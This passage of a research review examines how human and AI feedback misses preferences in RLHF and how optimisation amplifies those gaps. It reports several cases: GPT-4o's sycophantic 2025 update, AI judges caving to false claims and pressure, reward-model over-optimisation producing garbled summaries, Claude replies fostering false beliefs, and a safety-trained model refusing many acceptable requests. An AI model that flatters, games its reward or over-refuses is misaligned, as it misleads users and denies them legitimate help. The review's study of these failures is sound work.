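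They then collected 2,700 judgements from people on 100 requests, using three pairs of models. One group of raters saw no context, a second saw context that the models hadn't had, and a third judged replies that the models had written with the context. AI judges did the same tasks on the full set of requests. The table shows the first model's lead over the second in each pair, in percentage points.

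| | People, no context | People, context for raters only | People, context for raters and models | AI judges, no context | AI judges, context for judges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over Gemini 1.5 Flash | −9 | −10 | +20 | −14 | +8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Llama 3.1 405B | +21 | +9 | +31 | 0 | −10 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Jamba 1.5 Large | −15 | −13 | +15 | +16 | −6 |

Giving context only to the human raters never changed which model won. Their rankings changed for two of the three pairs when the models also had the context and so wrote different replies. The AI judges changed their ranking of every pair when only they had the context, although their first ranking of Claude and Llama was nearly a tie. But overall win rates can hide individual changes that cancel out. Claude's lead among human raters did shrink from 21 points to 9, while ties rose from 4% to 18%.

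Raters who were given context were also less likely to justify their verdicts by style, tone or length, by roughly 5 to 7 points. The procedure may partly explain this, because these raters first had to mark whether each reply met each requirement in the context. The context both told raters that this user has high blood pressure and reminded them that blood pressure matters when the subject is coffee. Only the reminder addresses preferences raters forget to express, and the design doesn't separate its effect from that of the new information.

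*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that explanations of the request improved AI judges' safety verdicts on one set of requests but had no significant effect on another. Irrelevant context made little difference to most of the judges.

Raters also make assumptions about the system they are helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed a faster drive that would be dangerous if the car copied it imperfectly. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Each group had 46 people after exclusions.

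People who had seen the crash video favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the competent driving video did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

The crash may simply have made safety more salient, but it was also evidence about how well the car drives, which a careful rater should use. Dandekar and colleagues take the second view, arguing that raters should ask how an action would turn out for the trained system, which may be far from perfect. They simulated an agent crossing a grid with a cliff at one edge. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on the preferences of a simulated rater who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who assumed flawless movement. When the agent did move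 flawlessly, the average return was 7.9 with a rater who assumed this and 3.5 with one who assumed random moves half the time.

An experiment could separate the effect of salience from the effect of information by telling some people that the crash footage showed a different car. The footage would still remind them of safety, but it wouldn't be evidence about the car they were judging.

### The same rater on another occasion

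*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, measured how stable raters' preferences were. In the study, 87 people compared replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on their personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for replies they had originally called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

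Suppose each person has a settled favourite in every pair and picks it with probability q on each occasion, independently. The two choices then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. On these assumptions, a single choice differs from the person's settled favourite one time in five. Collecting more answers from the same person would average out such errors, but not a steady oversight.

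Ghafouri and colleagues found that people rate similar requests inconsistently, and that the inconsistency tends to go in one direction. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, and looked for pairs of similar requests rated by the same person. When the two requests had the same meaning but different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

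On average, the more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. People who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency.

Ordinary noise should push ratings up about as often as down, but occasional oversight would mostly push harm ratings down. For example, a rater might believe a request deserves a harm rating of 90, but miss the danger one time in four and rate it 10. That rater would average 70 and would rate two wordings of the request differently 37.5% of the time. A group of such raters would look both inconsistent and permissive, as the raters in PluriHarms did.

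But the rating scale could produce the same pattern even if raters overlooked nothing. Someone whose ratings average 95 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone whose ratings average 50. People who rate nearly everything as extremely harmful will therefore tend to look consistent, however carefully they read. If that explains the result, removing inconsistent raters gives more influence to strict raters rather than attentive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

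### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a psychological technique in which experimenters secretly swap what people have chosen. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies. Four times, the page asking them to explain their choice presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which confused Lucifer with the planet itself, this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

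The 91% that went unreported might suggest that people hardly have preferences about such replies. Their explanations give a more mixed picture.

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported that the reply was the wrong one | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the reply they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace | 35.5% |

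In over a third of cases, people still had reasons for their original choice in mind and apparently didn't notice that the text on the screen didn't match. Only 21% clearly borrowed reasons from the reply they had rejected. AI models did the initial sorting, followed by a manual check.

Wu's experiment suggests that a developer who asks raters why they chose a draft, hoping to discover a preference that the label missed, may receive reasons that played no part in the choice. It doesn't show that the original labels were wrong, because Wu never asked participants to choose again. Raters' explanations still carry some information. In Community Alignment, 60% of them matched at least one feature that Movva and colleagues' method had detected in the same pair, compared with 33% for features absent from the pair.

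Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some labels at random. Reversing 10% of them reduced the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by less than one percentage point. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected replies was more sensitive, and halved when 16% of the labels were reversed. For a larger model, halving the gap took 33%. The effect also depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

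A developer who tracked only accuracy could miss much of this damage. But random reversals imitate noise, which weakens every preference in the data. If every rater overlooks the same rule, their other preferences stay as strong as before, so neither measure would reveal the omission.

Replacing people with AI judges brings different problems. Wu tested fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. After a model had picked a reply and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Noticing the switch is easier for a model than for a person, because the model's earlier answer is still in the text it is processing. When the models had first given only their choice, without an explanation they could refer back to, acceptance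 rose significantly for four of them. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but called the other reply much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. This makes it hard to test an AI judge for omitted preferences by pointing out what it missed. If a judge reverses its verdict after someone mentions Mrs Okafor's privacy, it could be responding to the disclosure or merely to the pressure.

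### What agreement between raters can show

Some studies suggest that comparison improves judgement. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three translators judged each translation under all three methods. The table shows their agreement on which translation was better, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

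| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement rose but remained modest. The translators became much more consistent at marking an error that appeared in both translations. For Chinese to English, they marked the same words in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

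Raters also marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations when they saw translations side by side. They had previously labeled some of these as style or terminology errors. But a review of 50 passages from one system found many accuracy errors that they hadn't marked at all when they saw that translation alone.

This is the closest evidence in these studies of raters leaving out something they care about. The translators knew that accuracy errors counted, but they missed some when they saw only one translation and marked them when they had a second to compare. The evidence has gaps, since the single-translation work dated from 2023 and the side-by-side work from 2024, and English to German showed no similar increase. Song and colleagues also suggest that comparison helps most when only one of the translations contains the error, which fits the tendency to ignore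 what two options share.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found that art experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The same people used both methods, unlike the crowdworkers in Bansal and colleagues' study. Agreement on the ranking of the paintings averaged 0.80 (where 1 means identical rankings) for comparisons and 0.70 for scores from 1 to 5. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of subject and quality, and comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

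A likely reason experts agree more on comparisons than on scores is that one expert may give a 4 where another gives a 3, while judging which output is better requires no shared scale. This is a good reason to use comparisons for ranking, but agreement doesn't show that the experts considered everything they regard as relevant, because they may all have overlooked the same thing.

Raters can agree less often as they become more attentive. Suppose the warmer of two drafts names Mrs Okafor, and each rater independently notices the name with probability p. Raters who notice it reject the draft, and the others choose it for its warmth. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 to 1/2 as p rises from 0 to 1/2.

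| Raters who notice the name | Chance that two raters agree | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | The draft with the name |
| 30% | 58% | The draft with the name |
| 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 70% | 58% | The discreet draft |
| 98% | 96% | The discreet draft |

If a new evaluation form raised the share of raters who notice a privacy problem from 2% to 30%, it would be a great improvement for privacy, but agreement between raters would drop from 96% to 58%. A developer who chose forms by rater agreement would go back to the old one. Discarding the pairs on which raters disagree would do similar harm, because it would remove most of the objections from raters who noticed the problem.

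## What goes wrong when a system is optimised on incomplete feedback?

If raters overlook Mrs Okafor's name, they first produce a few misleading labels. The greater damage comes when an algorithm changes the system to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, because a gap that made no difference to the drafts raters saw can then affect everything the system writes.

### How a rare fault becomes a habit

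Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises, averaged over the system's outputs, as

score − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. At the best solution this quantity is the same for every output, because otherwise the system could do better by shifting probability towards the outputs where it is higher. Rearranging shows that each output's new probability is proportional to

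starting probability × exp(score/β)

Suppose the starting model names another customer in one reply out of 1,000, always as part of a reassuring story. The reward model gives no weight to the disclosure and adds one point to these replies for warmth. All other replies get equal scores.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Replies that name a customer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
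| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main experiments, though the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores.

If the stories earned no extra points, the rate would stay at 0.1% for every β. So an omission does harm in this example only because breaking the rule raises the system's score on something else. That is probably common, since people tend to make rules where someone could gain by breaking them.

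### When the neglected attribute pays for the others

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such trade-offs make optimisation harmful overall. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all reach their maximum. A system keeps increasing a reward that covers only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a minimum level.

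The first proof shows that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward, so it would not yet have settled.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's losses can become as large as you like under two conditions:

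- Whatever level of value the person wants, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads somewhere impossible or bad.
- At least one unrewarded attribute has a low enough floor.

The result holds regardless of which attributes the reward covers or which algorithm optimises it. If the boundedness condition fails, at least one incomplete reward avoids the unlimited loss.

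Here is a case with two attributes, warmth (w) and discretion (d). Suppose w + d can't exceed 6, because the most reassuring stories are the most specific about other customers. The company values a reply at

−2^(−w) − 2^(−d)

where zero would be perfect and each extra point of an attribute halves its remaining shortfall. The reward counts only warmth.

| Warmth, which is also the reward | Discretion | Value to the company |
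|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.53 |
| 7 | −1 | −2.01 |
| 9 | −3 | −8.00 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the starting replies are too cold. After that, the reward keeps rising while the value falls. If discretion can't go below 1, the company ends up no worse off than it began. If discretion can fall to −3, the company ends up much worse off, and if discretion has no lower limit, the company's losses are unlimited.

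The harm depends on diminishing returns. If the value were 2w + d instead, a point of warmth would always be worth two points of discretion, and ignoring discretion would do no harm. Diminishing returns seem more realistic for privacy, because no amount of warmth would justify printing a customer's address.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Rewarding any two of these eventually leaves the total value below its starting point. The designers leave out well-being because it is very hard to measure, but the mathematics would be the same if they had forgotten it.

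### How much feedback would be enough?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. Their argument doesn't use a list of attributes, and it covers any reward that scores outcomes, including reward models fitted to human choices.

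They begin with a contrast between incompetence and competence. A robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superbly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two levels of performance. To stay above the threshold, under their assumptions, the reward must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

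(1/p) × [V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

The logarithms are to base 2. V is the threshold and v is roughly what a capable system achieves with an arbitrary reward. The probability p describes how easily a capable system could bring about the single most attainable outcome. Any given safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes.

Suppose V = 0.5 and v = 0.001. The bracket is then about four bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs about four million bits. Each choice between two given outputs provides at most one bit, so the developer would need at least four million choices. Marklund and colleagues think real requirements are far larger. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions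 of outcomes.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Under that assumption, a system that learns a reply shouldn't name Mrs Okafor learns nothing about whether it may name her neighbour. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and argue that the requirement would still be very large. Real preferences are much more connected than that. Anything a reward model retains from its language-model training also counts towards the requirement.

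Their other main result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However little information the developer can supply, there is usually some reward and some limited amount of optimisation that beats doing nothing. Their formula for limited optimisation has the same form as the one for the drift penalty, so it describes what developers do when they choose a moderate β.

All of these results could occur with perfectly attentive raters, who would still leave gaps in their feedback if they had time to answer only a few thousand questions. Salience can affect which preferences are missing and whether anyone notices the consequences.

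### Five failures and their likely causes

The table applies three questions to the best-known cases. The cases from 2017 and 2020 are old, but developers learned much of what they know about over-optimisation from them.

| Case | Did people hold the preference? | Did the feedback omit it? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Pong rallies (2017) | Yes, by design | Partly | Too little variety in the clips |
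| Garbled summaries (2020) | Yes | Largely | Reward model error on unfamiliar text |
| US crisis line (2024) | Very probably | Yes, for some raters | Vague instructions, missing facts or salience |
| Flattering GPT-4o (2025) | Many users did | Some of it did | How OpenAI combined its signals, perhaps with help from salience |
| Loss of autonomy (2026) | Some users did | Probably | Differs between users |

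*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes a system that learned Atari games from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. In one test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies. Rater oversight wasn't the cause, because a program supplied the labels for this test and always favoured the clip with the higher game score. The researchers blame the change in the system's play during training. Clips from the early games conveyed only part of what the score rewards. Similarly, if all the drafts a rater compares are discreet, the comparisons convey nothing about the rater's preferences on disclosure.

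The simulated robot tasks in the same experiments normally penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. A rater worried about motor wear would have had no way to express it. The instructions also told contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which deliberately ruled out many background concerns.

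Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, they trained several systems against an early version of it, using penalties of different strengths to limit the optimisation. People then compared the results with summaries written by the posters themselves. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made people like them less, and eventually a higher score from the reward model predicted a worse summary. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea to change a "policy".

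These raters cared about clear English. Their instructions listed clarity second among the qualities of a good summary, and they rejected the garbled summaries when they saw them. But the reward model's training data contained hardly any such writing. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a system trained by reinforcement learning, and that training had barely changed the system. The average of the logarithm in the drift penalty was 1.8 for that system and 250 for the one that produced the garbled text. The reward model failed to generalise, and salience had little to do with it, because phrases like "pls halp" are easy to notice.

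In the same project, Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. People's choices expressed a preference for concise improvements, but the reward model learned it imperfectly. Anyone who saw only the resulting long summaries might have concluded that the raters had forgotten about length.

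### A crisis line for the wrong country

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which raters ranked replies to messages about self-harm. Some raters favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. These raters would presumably have agreed that a crisis number should work where the caller lives, so their rankings seem to have violated a background constraint.

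Mu and colleagues describe raters who favoured giving a US phone number in response to messages about self-harm. They attribute this to underspecified instructions, which led raters to fall back on personal biases. Salience could also explain it, since a phone number is concrete and obviously helpful, while the user's country may not come to mind. But raters may not have known the country, because a message about self-harm often doesn't reveal where its author lives. If they assumed that most users were American, giving the number could have been a reasonable gamble.

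A developer could test for forgetting by reminding half the raters that users live in many countries, without saying where any particular user lives. If the reminder alone led raters to prefer replies that ask for the user's location or list several numbers, they had probably overlooked something they cared about. If their rankings changed only when they were given an explicit rule, vague instructions would be the better explanation.

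The project also produced a trade-off like the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In human evaluations, a system trained only to be helpful answered 98% of acceptable requests, but about 6% of its replies overall contained disallowed content. Adding human safety labels eliminated the unsafe replies in this test, but the system then answered only 85% of acceptable requests. The reward model may have learned the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly. Raters hadn't forgotten that harmless questions should be answered, since they had months of experience with similar instructions and their data included acceptable requests.

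### Ratings that reflect the moment

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may together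 have made the model more sycophantic.

If this is right, OpenAI's existing feedback did contain a preference against flattery, which the company weakened. The thumbs ratings may still have omitted that preference. Salience bias could explain the omission, because someone who reads that their business plan is brilliant notices the compliment immediately, while any harm from believing it comes later. But people who ask for an opinion of their plan often can't tell whether the praise is deserved, so missing information could explain the ratings equally well.

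*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI told testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers still felt that the model was slightly "off", but positive ratings from users persuaded the company to launch it. Because those testers had noticed a problem, salience can't explain why their concern had no effect; the company gave it too little weight.

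Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer the best evidence that people sometimes regret following an AI model's replies. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their values, or act in ways they wouldn't endorse. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably discourage these risks.

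A risky conversation doesn't necessarily do harm, so high ratings for risky conversations don't show that users were mistaken. The cases of actual harm are more informative. In about 50 of them, users had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or helped them plan. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users did prefer to sound like themselves. The remark about intuition suggests that some of them had doubts at the time but overrode them, which is closer to underweighting a preference than to forgetting it.

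In about 50 other cases, users had adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and most still held them at the end of the conversation. These users may value truth as much as anyone, but they can't mark a reply down for confirming something they believe is true. A reminder to consider accuracy would probably not have helped, because they lacked the information to recognise the error.

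Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer to AI models. Users in these conversations often asked directly for verdicts and scripts. If they would still want this help after careful thought, a high rating reflects their considered preference and omits nothing. Asking the same people to rate the conversation again a month later would help distinguish a lasting wish from a passing one, except among users who still hold a false belief.

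### Do fresh comparisons solve the problem?

Developers can keep collecting comparisons while the system trains. If the system starts to name other customers, the names will appear in the drafts that raters see. Raters will reject those drafts, and the updated reward model will penalise disclosure without anyone having to think of the rule in advance.

The Pong experiment supports this approach, because the endless rallies appeared when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. They concluded that human feedback should continue throughout. Stiennon and colleagues also updated their reward model as they went. They trained its final version on well over a thousand comparisons that included summaries from systems optimised against the previous version, but didn't test how much of the improvement came from this.

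Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason why updating the reward helps. In their model, a person chooses a new reward at regular intervals, covering the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most value for a given amount of resources. In the two-attribute example, the starting reply has 1 point of warmth and 5 of discretion, so warmth is 16 times as sensitive as discretion and the company should reward it. When both are at 3 points, their sensitivities are equal and the company should stop rewarding warmth.

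They prove that this procedure helps as long as the system wastes nothing and changes slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. A wasteful system might destroy a lot of discretion for a tiny gain in warmth, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Speed matters because a company that first checks when warmth has reached 7 will find that the value has fallen to −2. The person must also see the current state accurately, which raters may fail to do.

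The table shows how the share of raters who notice a disclosure affects the system's behaviour. It uses the earlier example, in which the system originally names a customer in one reply out of 1,000 and β is 0.1. Raters compare a draft that contains a name with a discreet draft that is one point less warm. Those who notice the name almost always reject the draft that contains it, and the others choose that draft 73% of the time. The figures hold if the reward model has enough of these comparisons to fit the choices exactly.

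| Raters who notice | Choices for the draft with the name | Its lead in score | Replies that name a customer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 | 96% |
| 10% | 66% | +0.65 | 41% |
| 20% | 58% | +0.34 | 3% |
| 30% | 51% | +0.05 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 37% | −0.55 | less than 0.001% |

A minority of attentive raters can therefore help a lot. But the result is fragile when few raters notice, as halving β to 0.05 raises the figure in the 20% row from 3% to 49%. Once more than about 32% of raters notice, the draft with the name scores lower than the discreet one, so stronger optimisation makes disclosures rarer.

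The comparisons must also contain the fault. At the original rate, 1,000 random pairs would include only about two drafts that name a customer. Once 13% of replies do so, the same number of pairs would include about 260 such drafts. Fresh comparisons therefore provide the most evidence about a violation after it has become common. In the Atari and robot experiments, the researchers roughly halved the rate of labelling each time the length of training doubled. This saves labour, but it means that faults that emerge late get less scrutiny.

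Violations that are hard to see are a more serious problem. Suppose half of raters notice a full name and address, but only 2% notice a reference to "a lady at the top of Mill Lane", which is enough for her neighbours to identify her. Training on fresh comparisons would remove the names but leave the hints, which raters would still reward for their warmth. The remaining breaches would be the ones raters are worst at spotting, and the company might take the lack of objections as evidence that its system had become discreet. Confident factual errors could survive in the same way, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive text.

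Marklund and colleagues also recommend that systems keep learning people's preferences after training begins, partly by querying people about outcomes whose value is uncertain to the system. They do not establish when this would prevent a catastrophe. It would not help with a rule that raters consistently overlook, because the reward model would predict with high confidence that the rule doesn't matter, so the system would not query anyone about it.

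Adding new feedback can also repeat the old mistake. OpenAI added thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users to GPT-4o's training, and has said that these ratings contributed to the model's flattery. Users complained about the updated model within days. They could evidently recognise the flattery and object to it in their own words, even though users' thumbs ratings had helped to produce it.

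## Do demonstrations carry the constraints that comparisons miss?

Demonstrations have an advantage over comparisons because people can follow a rule without thinking about it. A customer service worker who never gossips about customers will probably write a discreet reply out of habit, even on a day when they would overlook a customer's name in someone else's draft. But a developer can't learn the rule from that reply without knowing what else the worker could have written.

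### A shortcut nobody takes

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Constraint inference does the same for rules. Suppose one route to a gate takes 4 steps across a flower bed, and another takes 6 steps around it. Researchers often assume that people choose each route with probability proportional to exp(−steps), so they usually take the shorter one but not always. A walker who felt free to cross the bed would go around it with probability

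exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.12

and would do so three times in a row with probability 0.0017. A walker with a rule against crossing would go around every time. Three detours are therefore about 590 times as likely if the walker has the rule. An observer who initially thought there was a 1% chance of such a rule should now think there is an 86% chance.

If there is no shortcut across the bed, both walkers take the 6-step route every time, so the observer's estimate stays at 1% however many trips they make.

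Even when a shortcut is available, the detours don't show how strong the rule is. They suggest that the walker would take two extra steps to spare the flowers, but they don't show whether the walker would take twenty.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons and demonstrations as choices from different sets of options. In a comparison, the person chooses between two options they are shown, while in a demonstration they choose implicitly from everything they could have done. This can make a demonstration more informative. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their choice can reveal that they want the robot to stay off the rug, but not that they want it to reach the goal. A demonstration can reveal both, because the person could have stopped somewhere else.

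However, the developer has to guess which options the demonstrator was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of the paper's simulations, a demonstrator walked through lava because they never considered a safe path that ended somewhere other than the goal. The robot assumed they had rejected the safe path, and badly misjudged how much they wanted to avoid lava.

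The same problem affects the flower bed example. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the walker has never noticed the shortcut. Three detours then raise the probability of a rule from 1% to only about 5%, because a walker who hadn't noticed the shortcut would also make all three. A demonstrator who overlooks an opportunity therefore seems to hold a rule that they don't. Inattention causes the opposite error in comparisons, where a rater who overlooks a breach seems not to hold a rule that they do.

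### From detours to a list of rules

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a procedure. It requires a map of the possible actions and a known reward, such as minus the distance travelled.

1. Calculate how likely each path would be if everything were allowed.
2. List candidate constraints, each of which forbids one location, one action or one feature of the surroundings.
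3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration violates.
4. Choose the remaining candidate that rules out the most probability. The paths it leaves must share all the probability, so this makes the demonstrations as likely as possible.
5. Add it to the list, recalculate and repeat, until another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

The last step is essential because, without a stopping rule or some limit on the candidate constraints, the best explanation would be that everything the demonstrator didn't do was forbidden.

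Suppose the walker could also reach the gate by climbing a wall, which takes as much effort as 12 steps.

| Route | Effort in steps | Share of trips if everything is allowed | Share if the flower bed is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the flower bed | 4 | 88% | 0% |
| Around it | 6 | 12% | 99.8% |
| Over the wall | 12 | 0.03% | 0.2% |

If the walker always goes around the flower bed, the procedure first forbids crossing it, which raises the probability of each detour from 12% to 99.8%. Forbidding climbing the wall too would add only 0.2 percentage points, so the procedure stops. The walker may object just as strongly to climbing other people's walls, but has never had a reason to climb one.

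Scobee and Sastry encountered this in a simulated 9-by-9 grid. From 100 demonstrations, their procedure found several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly anyone would have made that move even without the ban.

The researchers also learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The procedure correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear squares as blocked. This shows the method can work on human movement, but the volunteers were avoiding a visible object rather than following an unstated rule.

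Because of the third step, a single lapse can make the procedure miss a constraint. If one walker in a hundred absent-mindedly cuts across the flower bed, the procedure discards the rule that the other ninety-nine followed. Scobee and Sastry suggest that future work relax the requirement that every demonstration obey the constraint.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. A robot told to carry a box across a room should avoid breaking a vase on the way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls this an implicit safety constraint. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people easily forget to mention such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them, and proposes that the robot infer them from the state of the room.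 If someone has walked around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, they have probably been avoiding it.

For each reward that Alice might have been pursuing, their method simulates the ways she could have acted and calculates how likely the room would be to end up in its present state. It then picks the reward that makes this state most likely and adds it to the reward for the robot's task.

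The longer a vase stays intact, the stronger the evidence that the person around it cares about it. If someone who didn't care had a 30% chance of breaking it each day, it would survive ten days only about 3% of the time. But a vase on a high shelf would survive either way, so finding it intact doesn't show whether the person cares.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds. The table compares it with following only the instructions and with a simple penalty for changing anything.

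| What the robot should do | Instructions alone | Penalty for any change | Inference from the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in its path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, without being asked | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery, without being asked | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

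The penalty for change made the robot smash the toy train to stop it moving. The inference method correctly identified that Alice wanted the train intact but didn't mind where it was.

The robot failed to avoid the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and then it avoided the vase. The extra uncertainty helped by luck, since Alice's behaviour hadn't provided any more evidence.

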